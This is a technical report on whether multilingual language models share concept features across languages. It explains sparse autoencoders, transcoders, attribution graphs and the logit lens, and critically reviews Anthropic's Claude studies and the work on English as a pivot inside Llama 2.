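# Language-independent concept features in open multilingual models

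## Background: what a feature is, and what makes one language-independent

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles text in many languages. Its design does not determine how it stores what it learns. The model could store the concept of smallness once and use it for English "small", French "petit" and Chinese "小", or it could store a separate copy for each language. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the inner workings of neural networks, investigate this by examining a network's activity while it processes text. A language-independent feature is a pattern in that activity that responds to the same concept or grammatical property in several languages.

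The best-known claims about such features come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported them in Claude 3 Sonnet, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reported them in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders cannot inspect either model, so other groups have looked for similar features in models that anyone can download.

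### From text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately.

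Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out in two equations, simplified here:

$$x_{mid} = x_{in} + \text{Attention}(x_{in}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$x_{out} = x_{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

The vector x_in enters the layer, and x_out leaves it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because the design is additive, a researcher can add a vector to the stream or subtract one from it at layer 10, and layers 11 onwards will process the altered vector like any other.

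After the last layer comes the word-prediction step. The model compares the vector at the last token with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which yields a score for each candidate, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then appends a token to the text and repeats the whole procedure. (Applying this last step to a middle layer, to see which word that layer already favours, is the technique known as the logit lens.)

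### Why single neurons are a poor unit, and what replaces them

A neuron is the smallest working part of an MLP, a single number that changes with the input. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron is active in unrelated contexts. This makes them harder to study than if each stood for one thing.

A likely cause is superposition. A space of 2,560 dimensions has only 2,560 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, though the concepts interfere with each other somewhat. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge counterexamples to this hypothesis but still consider it a valuable framework.

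Polysemantic neurons are a particular problem for multilingual questions. A neuron might be active on French recipes and on English contract law, and so respond to both languages without representing a concept they share. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) moves away from neurons for much the same reason, arguing that their mixed behaviour makes it hard to separate language-specific units from cross-lingual ones.

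A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding the directions themselves. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as follows:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

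The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the activation vector for one token at one layer, with n numbers in it;
- W_enc is a matrix with M rows, one per dictionary entry, where M is much larger than n, and b_enc is a list of M offsets;
- σ is a function that sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero;
- f(x) is the resulting list of M activations, nearly all of them zero;
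- W_dec is a matrix with M columns, each of which is the direction belonging to one entry, and b_dec is a fixed offset;
- x̂ is the reconstruction, which should come out close to x.

Each dictionary entry is a feature. The encoder determines when a feature is active and how strongly, and the matching decoder column is the direction the feature adds to the vector.

Training balances two demands. The reconstruction should be accurate, and few features should be active at once. Lieberum and colleagues minimise the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the number of active features:

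$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. Other groups instead keep only the K most active features. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) applies a dictionary of about 262,000 features to Gemma 3 4B, and only 100 to 150 of them are active on a typical token.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation instead of describing what the model represents at one point, so it is better for tracing how one feature influences another.

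An SAE learns its features without labels. Researchers label a feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active, and the label can be wrong or too narrow. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model may use. Most papers call both "features", which is convenient but hides the assumption that the two match.

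One weakness of dictionaries that matters for multilingual work is reconstruction error, because experiments on an SAE's features cannot test anything the SAE fails to reproduce. Qian and Scherrer measured fidelity as one minus the length of the error divided by the length of the original vector, so a perfect score is 1. At the last token of their prompts, public dictionaries scored 0.90 to 0.96 on Gemma 3 4B but only 0.26 to 0.55 on Llama-3.1-8B. Failing to find or manipulate a feature in the Llama dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

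The other weakness is that the researcher picks the number of features. With a larger dictionary, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones, so a single feature for "small" could become one for "small" in French and another for "small" in English. Any count of shared features therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

### Open models and public dictionaries

In this report, an open model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and with them a researcher can run the model, record every activation vector and change a vector in the middle of a run. The training data may not be public, so researchers often don't know how much French or Chinese text went into a model.

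Training dictionaries takes a lot of computation and storage. For Google's first collection, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Public dictionaries spare university groups this work, and much of the evidence from open models relies on a handful of these dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's second collection, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Alibaba's dictionaries for its own models.

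| Collection | Models it covers | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 256 SAEs and transcoders, with 32,000 or 128,000 features each | He and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; some layers of 27B | More than 400 SAEs, with 16,000 to 1 million features each; transcoders for 2B | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | SAEs and transcoders on all layers; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models | McDougall and colleagues |
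| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 14 groups of SAEs, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer | Qwen Team |

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the transcoder across all layers by letting each feature contribute to the output of its own layer and later ones.

### What "shared between languages" can mean

A language-specific feature is active mainly or only on text in one language. *Qwen-Scope* gives a clear example, in which a Qwen3 model prompted in English began to mix Chinese into its reply. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty reply and found a Chinese-language feature among the most active. When they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained.

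Features can be language-specific or language-independent to varying degrees. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature by its average activation on one language minus its average activation on the others, and this score has no natural cut-off. Similarly, a feature that behaves alike in English, French and Chinese may do nothing on Khmer text, and researchers usually haven't checked.

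A feature can also be shared in a stronger or a weaker sense, and papers do not always make clear which one they show.

In the weakest sense, a feature is language-independent if it is active in several languages. Testing this only requires running texts in those languages through the model and recording which features activate. But a feature that tracks the letters "chat" would pass, because it would be active on English sentences about conversation and French sentences about cats. Features for digits, commas or web addresses would also pass.

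A stronger claim is that the feature represents the same concept in each language. To support it, a researcher has to show, separately for each language, that the concept is present when the feature is active, a property Templeton and colleagues call specificity. Translated texts help, since a feature that is active on a paragraph and its translation but inactive on unrelated paragraphs probably responds to the content the two share.

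The strongest claim is that the feature affects the model's output in the same way in every language. A feature for largeness might be active on both "large" and the French "grand", and mean the same in both, while the model's French answer depends on other features. Testing the claim requires an intervention, in which the researcher removes the feature's contribution (ablation) or adds to it (steering) and checks whether the output changes in the same way across languages. Templeton and colleagues rightly treat this influence on behaviour as something to prove separately.

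Qian and Scherrer found that a clean feature can have no causal effect at the place where it was found, and that a signal with a large effect may have no clean feature. Their cases concern the choice of output language, not concepts. In Gemma 3 4B, fifty features accounted for 91 to 95 per cent of the difference between prompts with closely related target languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, but changing the relevant features at the last token did not switch the language. Copying in the entire vector hardly worked either, so the decision may depend on other tokens. By contrast, copying a vector from a run that translated into English put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English, while editing a few hand-checked language features left the share at its normal 0 to 5 per cent.

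Some parts of a model match across languages without being shared in any of these senses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that Lindsey and colleagues label "open-quote-in-language-X": one marks an open quotation mark in French text, another does so in Chinese, and so on. Each feature is specific to one language, but they all occupy the same position in the same arrangement, and replacing one language's set with another's changes the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues call such parts language-equivariant, whereas language-invariant parts are the same feature in every language. A method that counts features active in both French and Chinese would give the quotation-mark features a score of zero, even though the model organises the two languages alike.

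### Three accounts of what happens in the middle

If a prompt asks in French for the Chinese word for the opposite of "petit", the correct answer is "大". Under any theory, something in the model has to be specific to French at the start and to Chinese at the end, so the dispute is about the layers in between.

On the first account, each language has separate components. The model works out the opposite with its French components and passes the result to its Chinese ones. This is inefficient because ten languages would need ninety such links, one for each ordered pair, while a shared representation would need about twenty, one in and one out for each language. A model with enough capacity could still work this way for the few languages that dominate its training data.

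According to the English pivot hypothesis, the model internally translates the French into English, finds the opposite of "small" in English, and translates "large" into Chinese. This is plausible because English makes up most of the training text of many models. According to the shared concept space hypothesis, the middle layers represent smallness and oppositeness in a form that isn't specific to any language, though it may be closer to some languages than to others.

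| Test on the French prompt | Separate machinery | English pivot | Shared concept space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the features in the middle layers | French ones, then Chinese ones | Those for the English words "small" and "large" | Those for smallness and opposites in any language |
| Replace "small" with "rich", using features from an English prompt | No sensible change | Answer becomes Chinese for "poor" | Answer becomes Chinese for "poor" |
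| Suppress features tied to English words | Answer survives | Answer fails | Answer mostly survives |
| Include a distinction that English lacks, such as "tu" and "vous" | Can reach the Chinese answer | Lost, unless it takes another route | Can reach the Chinese answer |

Separate machinery is the easiest of these to refute, since a single concept that transfers from an English prompt to a Chinese answer counts against it. The other two are much harder to tell apart. If a model translated French into English internally, its English features would be active on French text, and a simple count would list them as shared. English words in the middle layers do not distinguish the two either, because a concept space close to English would also produce them. The experiments in the last two rows are more informative because they test whether the answer depends on anything specific to English.

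The accounts can also be combined. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence in the literature that models use multilingual representations and that English has a privileged role. They also found an intermediate view, in which the representations are multilingual but align best with English. For instance, a model might use shared concepts throughout and still default to English when it puts them into words.

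## What Anthropic reported about Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized model, Anthropic looked for features at a single layer and found some that were active on the same subject in many languages. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, Anthropic used different tools to trace how features at all layers combine to produce an answer, and measured how many active features a text shares with its translation.

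### One feature, many languages

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. They studied only that layer, so their results can't show whether languages share more features in the middle of the model than elsewhere.

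The dictionaries were also less complete than their sizes suggest. Their reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent may have been unexplained. Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million.

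One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check whether it also responded to other languages, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary on every sentence.

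The result is more convincing because the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese names for the bridge translate the words "Golden Gate". A feature that depended on the sound or spelling of the English name would not have activated on them. The Greek name is weaker evidence because it imitates the English sound in another script.

Still, a famous landmark is an easy case, because its name refers to the same object in every language. Words such as "small" are harder, since languages can divide sizes differently. The check also recorded only whether the feature was active. In a separate experiment, Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not that it has the same effect in Korean as in English.

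### Whether the label fits the feature

A feature's label may be based on only a small minority of the texts that activate it. A feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" could therefore respond mostly to something else.

Ratings in the study partly support this objection. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label describes cleanly. Strong activations matched the labels very well, but weaker ones matched less well. The bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones in a sparse dictionary, so a feature's label may be wrong for much of the text that activates it.

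Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The strength of an activation may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may cover related ideas as well as the central one. The dictionary may have separated the features poorly, or the label may be slightly inaccurate. They add that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. Setting the weak ones to zero can make a feature more specific without making the reconstruction much less accurate.

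This is a good defence of the bridge example, where the feature was more active than any other. It is less helpful for counts of shared features, because counting every activation above zero gives a faint response to an unrelated monument the same weight as a strong response to the bridge.

### Tracing a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary for one layer can show that a feature is present, but not what the model does with it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features across all layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the equation by which it estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ:

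$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here a^ℓ′ is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ′, and the matrix W_dec turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The sum runs over layer ℓ and all earlier layers.

To study one prompt, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with these features. They then add back whatever the CLT got wrong, so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They also hold attention fixed, which means that information moves between tokens just as it did in the original run. Under these conditions, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

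$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The number a_s is the activation of s, and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. The attribution graph is the network of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then manually group features with similar meanings and roles.

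The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because some of the internal effects follow automatically from how they make the change. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from the successes. The multilingual example therefore shows that such a mechanism exists in Haiku, but we can infer little from it about how common the mechanism is.

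### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the same unfinished sentence in three languages. In English it was *The opposite of "small" is "*, in French *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, and in Chinese *"小"的反义词是"*. Each prompt stops after an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the answer or the start of it. The model's top predictions were "large", "grand" and "大".

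They divide the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (small) and a language. In the French graph, the parts work roughly as follows:

1. The tokenizer splits "contraire" into pieces. Features in the early layers put the pieces together and activate features for oppositeness, which are active in many languages.
2. Other multilingual features, on the token "petit", represent small size.
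3. At the last token, antonym features become active in the middle layers and lead to "say large" features, which raise the probability of words for "large" in several languages.
4. Features that mark an open quotation mark in French, or the beginning of a French document, track the language of the text.
5. The "say large" features and the French ones together activate features for saying "large" in French, and the model predicts "grand".

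The English and Chinese graphs have much the same arrangement, with their own language features in steps 4 and 5.

The groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, because a feature can be active without contributing much to the answer. So even for a very simple question, the features that mattered varied considerably with the language.

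The lower figure probably understates the sharing somewhat. A feature just above the pruning threshold in the French graph and just below it in the Chinese one counts as missing from the Chinese computation, even though its influence is nearly the same in both graphs. The dictionary may also contain two features for one mechanism, so Lindsey and colleagues describe the amount of generalisation they can detect as a lower bound.

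Step 3, where "small" becomes "large", poses a bigger problem. The antonym features seem to cause this change by altering attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. Lindsey and colleagues draw the antonym features' effect as a dotted line and call it a kind of counterexample to their own approach. Their evidence for the shared operation therefore depends heavily on the interventions.

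### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

In each intervention, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for one part of the task and inserted features from another prompt. The synonym features came from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*, and the heat features came from an English prompt with "hot" in place of "small". For the language swap, they exchanged the groups of features that detect each language.

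The strengths in the table are multiples of a feature's normal activation. A negative multiple pushes the feature below zero, which never happens in normal use.

| Part changed | Where the features are | Strength of old and new features | Answer to English prompt | Answer to French prompt | Answer to Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, from antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last token | −5× and +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
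| Operand, from small to hot | Early layers, token for "small" | −0.5× and +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | First few layers, last token | −5× and +6× | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French "grand" |

The French answers to the operation and operand swaps are slightly less certain than they look, because the model predicted only the tokens "min" and "f", and Lindsey and colleagues filled in the rest of each word.

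The operand swap is the most convincing of the three because it needed only modest changes. Heat features from an English sentence, set to 1.5 times their normal activation, were enough to make the model produce the word for "cold" in French and Chinese.

The operation swap needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, which they acknowledge is unnatural, and a network can behave oddly so far outside its usual range. They also increased the strength gradually and found that the synonym overtook the antonym at about four times the normal activation, with fairly similar crossover points in all three languages. This similarity is better evidence for a shared operation than the final answers are, because features belonging mainly to English would probably have taken effect at a lower strength on the English prompt.

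After the language swap, the model still gave the opposite of "small", but in a different language, which shows that the parts can vary independently.

Together, the swaps are strong evidence against separate mechanisms for each language, at least for this task. They do not distinguish the shared concept space from the English pivot, since either would produce these answers.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three other sentences in each language, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. The important multilingual features made up only 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the nodes in the graphs, but between 10 and 58 per cent of the paths ran through them. Two of the sentences are rather easy tests of the last step, because the answer for gold is "Au" in all three languages and the capital of Peru is "Lima" in both English and French.

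### Measuring overlap on translated paragraphs

Tracing a few sentences can't show how widespread shared features are, so Lindsey and colleagues also made a simpler measurement on a larger set of texts. They collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For one paragraph, one pair of languages and one layer, let A be the set of features active on one version and B the set active on the other. Feature overlap is then the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

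$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Some features are active on almost any paragraph, for example because they respond to full stops, so even unrelated texts have some active features in common. Lindsey and colleagues therefore calculated the same fraction for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. The evidence for shared meaning is the amount by which the fraction for translations exceeds this baseline.

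As an invented example, suppose an English paragraph about volcanoes activates 400 features at a middle layer and its French translation activates 350, with 150 features in both sets. Together the two sets contain 400 + 350 − 150 = 600 distinct features, so the overlap is 150 / 600 = 0.25. An unrelated French paragraph about tax law shares 50 features with the English one, which gives a baseline overlap of 0.07.

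| Invented case | Active in English | Active in French | Active in both | Active in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, middle layer | 400 | 350 | 150 | 600 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated paragraph, middle layer | 400 | 350 | 50 | 700 | 0.07 |
| Translation, first layer | 400 | 350 | 60 | 690 | 0.09 |
| Translation, middle layer, different dictionary | 400 | 350 | 100 | 650 | 0.15 |

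Even with an overlap of only 0.25, 43 per cent of the features active on the French paragraph in this example were also active on the English one. The last row shows how the choice of dictionary affects the measure. It assumes a different dictionary has split 50 of the shared features into an English copy and a French copy. The overlap then falls from 0.25 to 0.15, though the model is unchanged.

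In Claude 3.5 Haiku, overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the idea that the early layers turn pieces of words into concepts and the late layers turn concepts back into pieces of words. The highest mark on the scale of Lindsey and colleagues' plot is 0.3, so even in the middle layers, most features active on either version were active on only one.

The measurement covers only three languages, all with plenty of text available for training. Machine translation may also have raised the overlap, since Claude's translations could follow the English wording more closely than a French or Chinese writer would.

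### The comparison with a smaller model

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the measurement on a smaller model and found less overlap. The gap between the two models was largest for English with Chinese and for French with Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. It was smaller for English with French, where both models had more overlap.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features Haiku shares between languages is more than twice that of the smaller model, and presents this as growth with scale. It does not specify the layer, the pair of languages, or whether the figure allows for the baseline. Allowing for the baseline can change the ratio a lot. With invented overlaps of 0.25 for the larger model and 0.12 for the smaller one, the ratio is about 2, but subtracting a baseline of 0.07 from each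 raises it to 3.6.

The legend of the original plot labels the smaller model "18L", the name Ameisen and colleagues use for an 18-layer transformer that Anthropic built for research. Haiku is a commercial product, so the two may differ in training data and later fine-tuning as well as in size. Any of these differences could affect how much each model shares between languages, and comparing only two models can't separate their effects.

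The two models' dictionaries may also have differed in size. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. A larger dictionary could lower Haiku's overlap by splitting shared features, or raise it by isolating rare shared concepts that a smaller dictionary misses. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that scale caused the difference in overlap, though it is a reason to investigate scale.

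### English as the default output

Schut et al. and Wendler et al. had already reported that English plays a special role in other models. Lindsey et al. found that English has a special role in Haiku too, and their graphs suggest where it arises.

The multilingual "say large" features often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more than English answers did on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

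The features for English quotation marks also worked differently from the French and Chinese ones. A French context has to promote a French answer, but the English features had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English. They worked mostly by suppressing other features that would have held back the English word and favoured a foreign one. The strongest of these negative connections was to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and discourages it in other languages, especially English.

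Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use multilingual features and that English is the default output. The claim about English is narrower than saying that the model thinks in English, because it concerns the step from concept to word and is compatible with concepts that belong to no language. But the analysis comes from a small number of prompts, and they ask whether a model trained on a more even mixture of languages would have this default.

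Anthropic goes further in its summary, describing a shared abstract space of meanings and suggesting that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. This transfer is plausible if the same features serve both languages, but the swaps and the overlap measurement did not test it because neither involved teaching the model anything new.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

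Outsiders have no access to the weights of either Claude model, the dictionaries, the mixture of languages in the training data, the 18-layer model, or the details of that model's training. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots, and they attribute such decisions to safety and competition.

Anthropic published an interactive interface where readers can explore the attribution graphs for the published prompts and see examples of the text on which each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues provide guidance on training a CLT, details of the pruning procedure and the code for the interface. Other groups have used this work to build attribution graphs for open models, in a collaboration described by Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

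It is unclear whether the overlap results hold for later Claude models. Anthropic has since studied the values that newer models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, express in their answers, and found that Claude emphasises different values in English than in Portuguese, Indonesian or Chinese. That study did not measure the models' internal features.

The two studies make five claims that researchers can test on open models:

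1. **Single features serve many languages.** The same feature should be active on a concept in several languages and inactive on unrelated text.
2. **Circuits are shared, and their parts are separable.** Changing the operation or the operand should leave the language of the answer alone, and changing the language should leave the meaning alone. Swaps that work only within one language would count against this claim.
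3. **Sharing peaks in the middle layers.** The overlap between translations should exceed the baseline by more in the middle than at either end. A test needs dictionaries of similar quality at many layers.
4. **Sharing grows with scale.** The cleanest test would use models of different sizes with the same design and training data.
5. **English is privileged.** English should have an advantage over other languages somewhere in the computation, and a good test would show whether the advantage lies in the concepts themselves or only in the choice of words. If the cause is the amount of English in the training data, a more even mixture should weaken it.

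## Reading the middle layers as words: the English seen inside Llama 2

Much of the evidence that English has a privileged place inside multilingual models goes back to a 2024 study of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. The study used the logit lens, which needs only the model's own weights and no dictionary of features. It found that when these models translate a French word into Chinese, their middle layers favour the English word for the answer. Researchers still disagree about whether this means the models work in English.

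### How the logit lens works

The logit lens applies the model's word-prediction step to a middle layer. It multiplies that layer's vector by the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the stored vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}(U\,h^{(j)})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- h^(j) is the residual-stream vector after layer j, usually rescaled in the same way as the final vector;
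- U is the unembedding matrix, with 32,000 rows in Llama 2;
- U h^(j) is the list of token scores, or logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the technique in 2020. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so anyone can treat a middle-layer vector as if it were the final one. But training doesn't force the middle layers to use the same directions as the last layer, and in early layers the result is mostly noise.

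The tuned lens is a trained variant that corrects for this mismatch. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A and an offset b that bring the layer's vector close to the final one, and only then apply U:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}(U(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j))$$

The trained lens predicts the model's final answer better, but it could hide an English stage. Suppose a middle-layer vector stands for the English word "flower" and the final answer is "花". Because training pushes A and b towards the final answer, they could learn to translate "flower" into "花", and the English word would disappear from the result. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the untrained lens.

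### Prompts with only one right answer

Wendler and colleagues studied the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. English makes up 89.7 per cent of the training text. Chinese makes up only 0.13 per cent, but that is still about 2.6 billion of the two trillion training tokens.

A predicted token reveals a language only if it belongs to just one, and many don't. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore wrote prompts with an obvious next token that belongs to a single language. They used three tasks:

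- **Translation.** The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate.
- **Repetition.** The prompt shows four Chinese words, each written twice, then a fifth written once.
- **Cloze.** The prompt describes something without naming it, such as a thing that people give as a gift and find in gardens, and the model supplies the word. Two solved examples come first.

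Chinese was the cleanest case. The researchers searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and found 139, mostly nouns. The probability of Chinese at a given layer is then the probability of the Chinese word's token, and the probability of English is that of its translation's token. The two can add up to less than 1 because other tokens receive the rest.

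They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these take several tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word w:

$$P(\text{language}) = \sum_{t\, \in\, \text{Start}(w)} p^{(j)}(t)$$

They left out any word that begins with the same token as its English equivalent. French "photographier", for instance, shares "photo" with "photograph".

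### From "fleur" to "花"

One of the translation prompts ends with the French word "fleur" and asks for the Chinese. At the last token, the lens gives roughly this sequence:

1. In the first half of the layers, no sensible word stands out. Entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is about 14 bits. Guessing evenly among all 32,000 tokens would give about 15.
2. Around the middle, the probability of English "flower" rises sharply and entropy drops.
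3. "花" gains slowly, overtakes "flower", and rises steeply in the last few layers.

Step 2 is striking because the prompt contains no English. The same order appeared on the translation and cloze tasks at all three model sizes. Wendler and colleagues also found it in Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family.

Repeating Chinese words was an exception, with Chinese rising alongside English or even ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect tokenization is responsible, since having a single token for a whole word may make a detour through English less necessary. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. But their check on Estonian doesn't fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet when Llama-2-7B repeated them, Estonian also overtook English in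 the middle layers.

### Three phases and a "concept space"

These results seem to support the English pivot. Wendler and colleagues reached a different conclusion after examining the vectors geometrically.

A middle-layer vector can contain a lot of information that has no effect on the lens. If part of the vector is at right angles to every row of U, it changes none of the scores, though later layers can still use it. To estimate how much of a vector bears on the next token, the researchers defined its token energy E:

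$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\ \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\ \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here u_t is the row of U for token t. The numerator measures how closely h aligns with the rows on average, and the denominator how closely the rows align with each other. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model translating into Chinese, with the researchers' interpretation in the last column.

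| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None | Input space: combine tokens into words and larger units |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English | Concept space: represent the meaning of the answer |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese | Output space: choose a word in the target language |

Token energy rises only when Chinese takes over. One might expect it to rise at layer 41 if the model had translated the answer into an English word by then. Wendler and colleagues infer that the middle layers hold concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model saw so much English in training. On this view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

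The geometry is consistent with a concept space but doesn't prove that one exists. Either way, the model has to carry the context and the target language through the middle layers, and this information could keep token energy low even if the rest of the vector represented an English word. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the proposed space.

### How a language-free vector can read as English

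Their interpretation is nevertheless plausible, because the lens can output only vocabulary tokens. If a vector represents the concept of a flower and nothing about language, the lens will still output the word whose row of U scores highest.

An invented example shows how this could produce the English readings. Let c be a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept of a flower. Suppose the rows for the English and Chinese words are:

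$$u_{en} = 1.0\,c + e \qquad u_{zh} = 0.7\,c + z$$

The vectors e and z hold everything specific to each word, including its language, and are at right angles to c. The English word has the larger share of c because the model was trained more often to link the concept to that word.

Suppose a middle-layer vector is h = 10c, which has no English component. Its scores are 10 for "flower" and 7 for "花". Softmax turns this difference of 3 into a ratio of about 20 to 1, so "flower" receives 95 per cent of the two words' combined probability. A vector that does represent the English word, such as h = 10c + 4e, would also read as English, so we can't distinguish the two cases with the lens alone.

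### Models with another dominant language

Llama 2's training text is overwhelmingly English, so reading its middle layers can't show whether English itself matters or only the dominance of one language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two models built for Japanese, all three with 13 billion parameters. They fed the tokens of each answer into the model one at a time and multiplied the probabilities that the lens gave at a given layer, because Japanese words often take several tokens. Their test set had 166 words or phrases in four languages.

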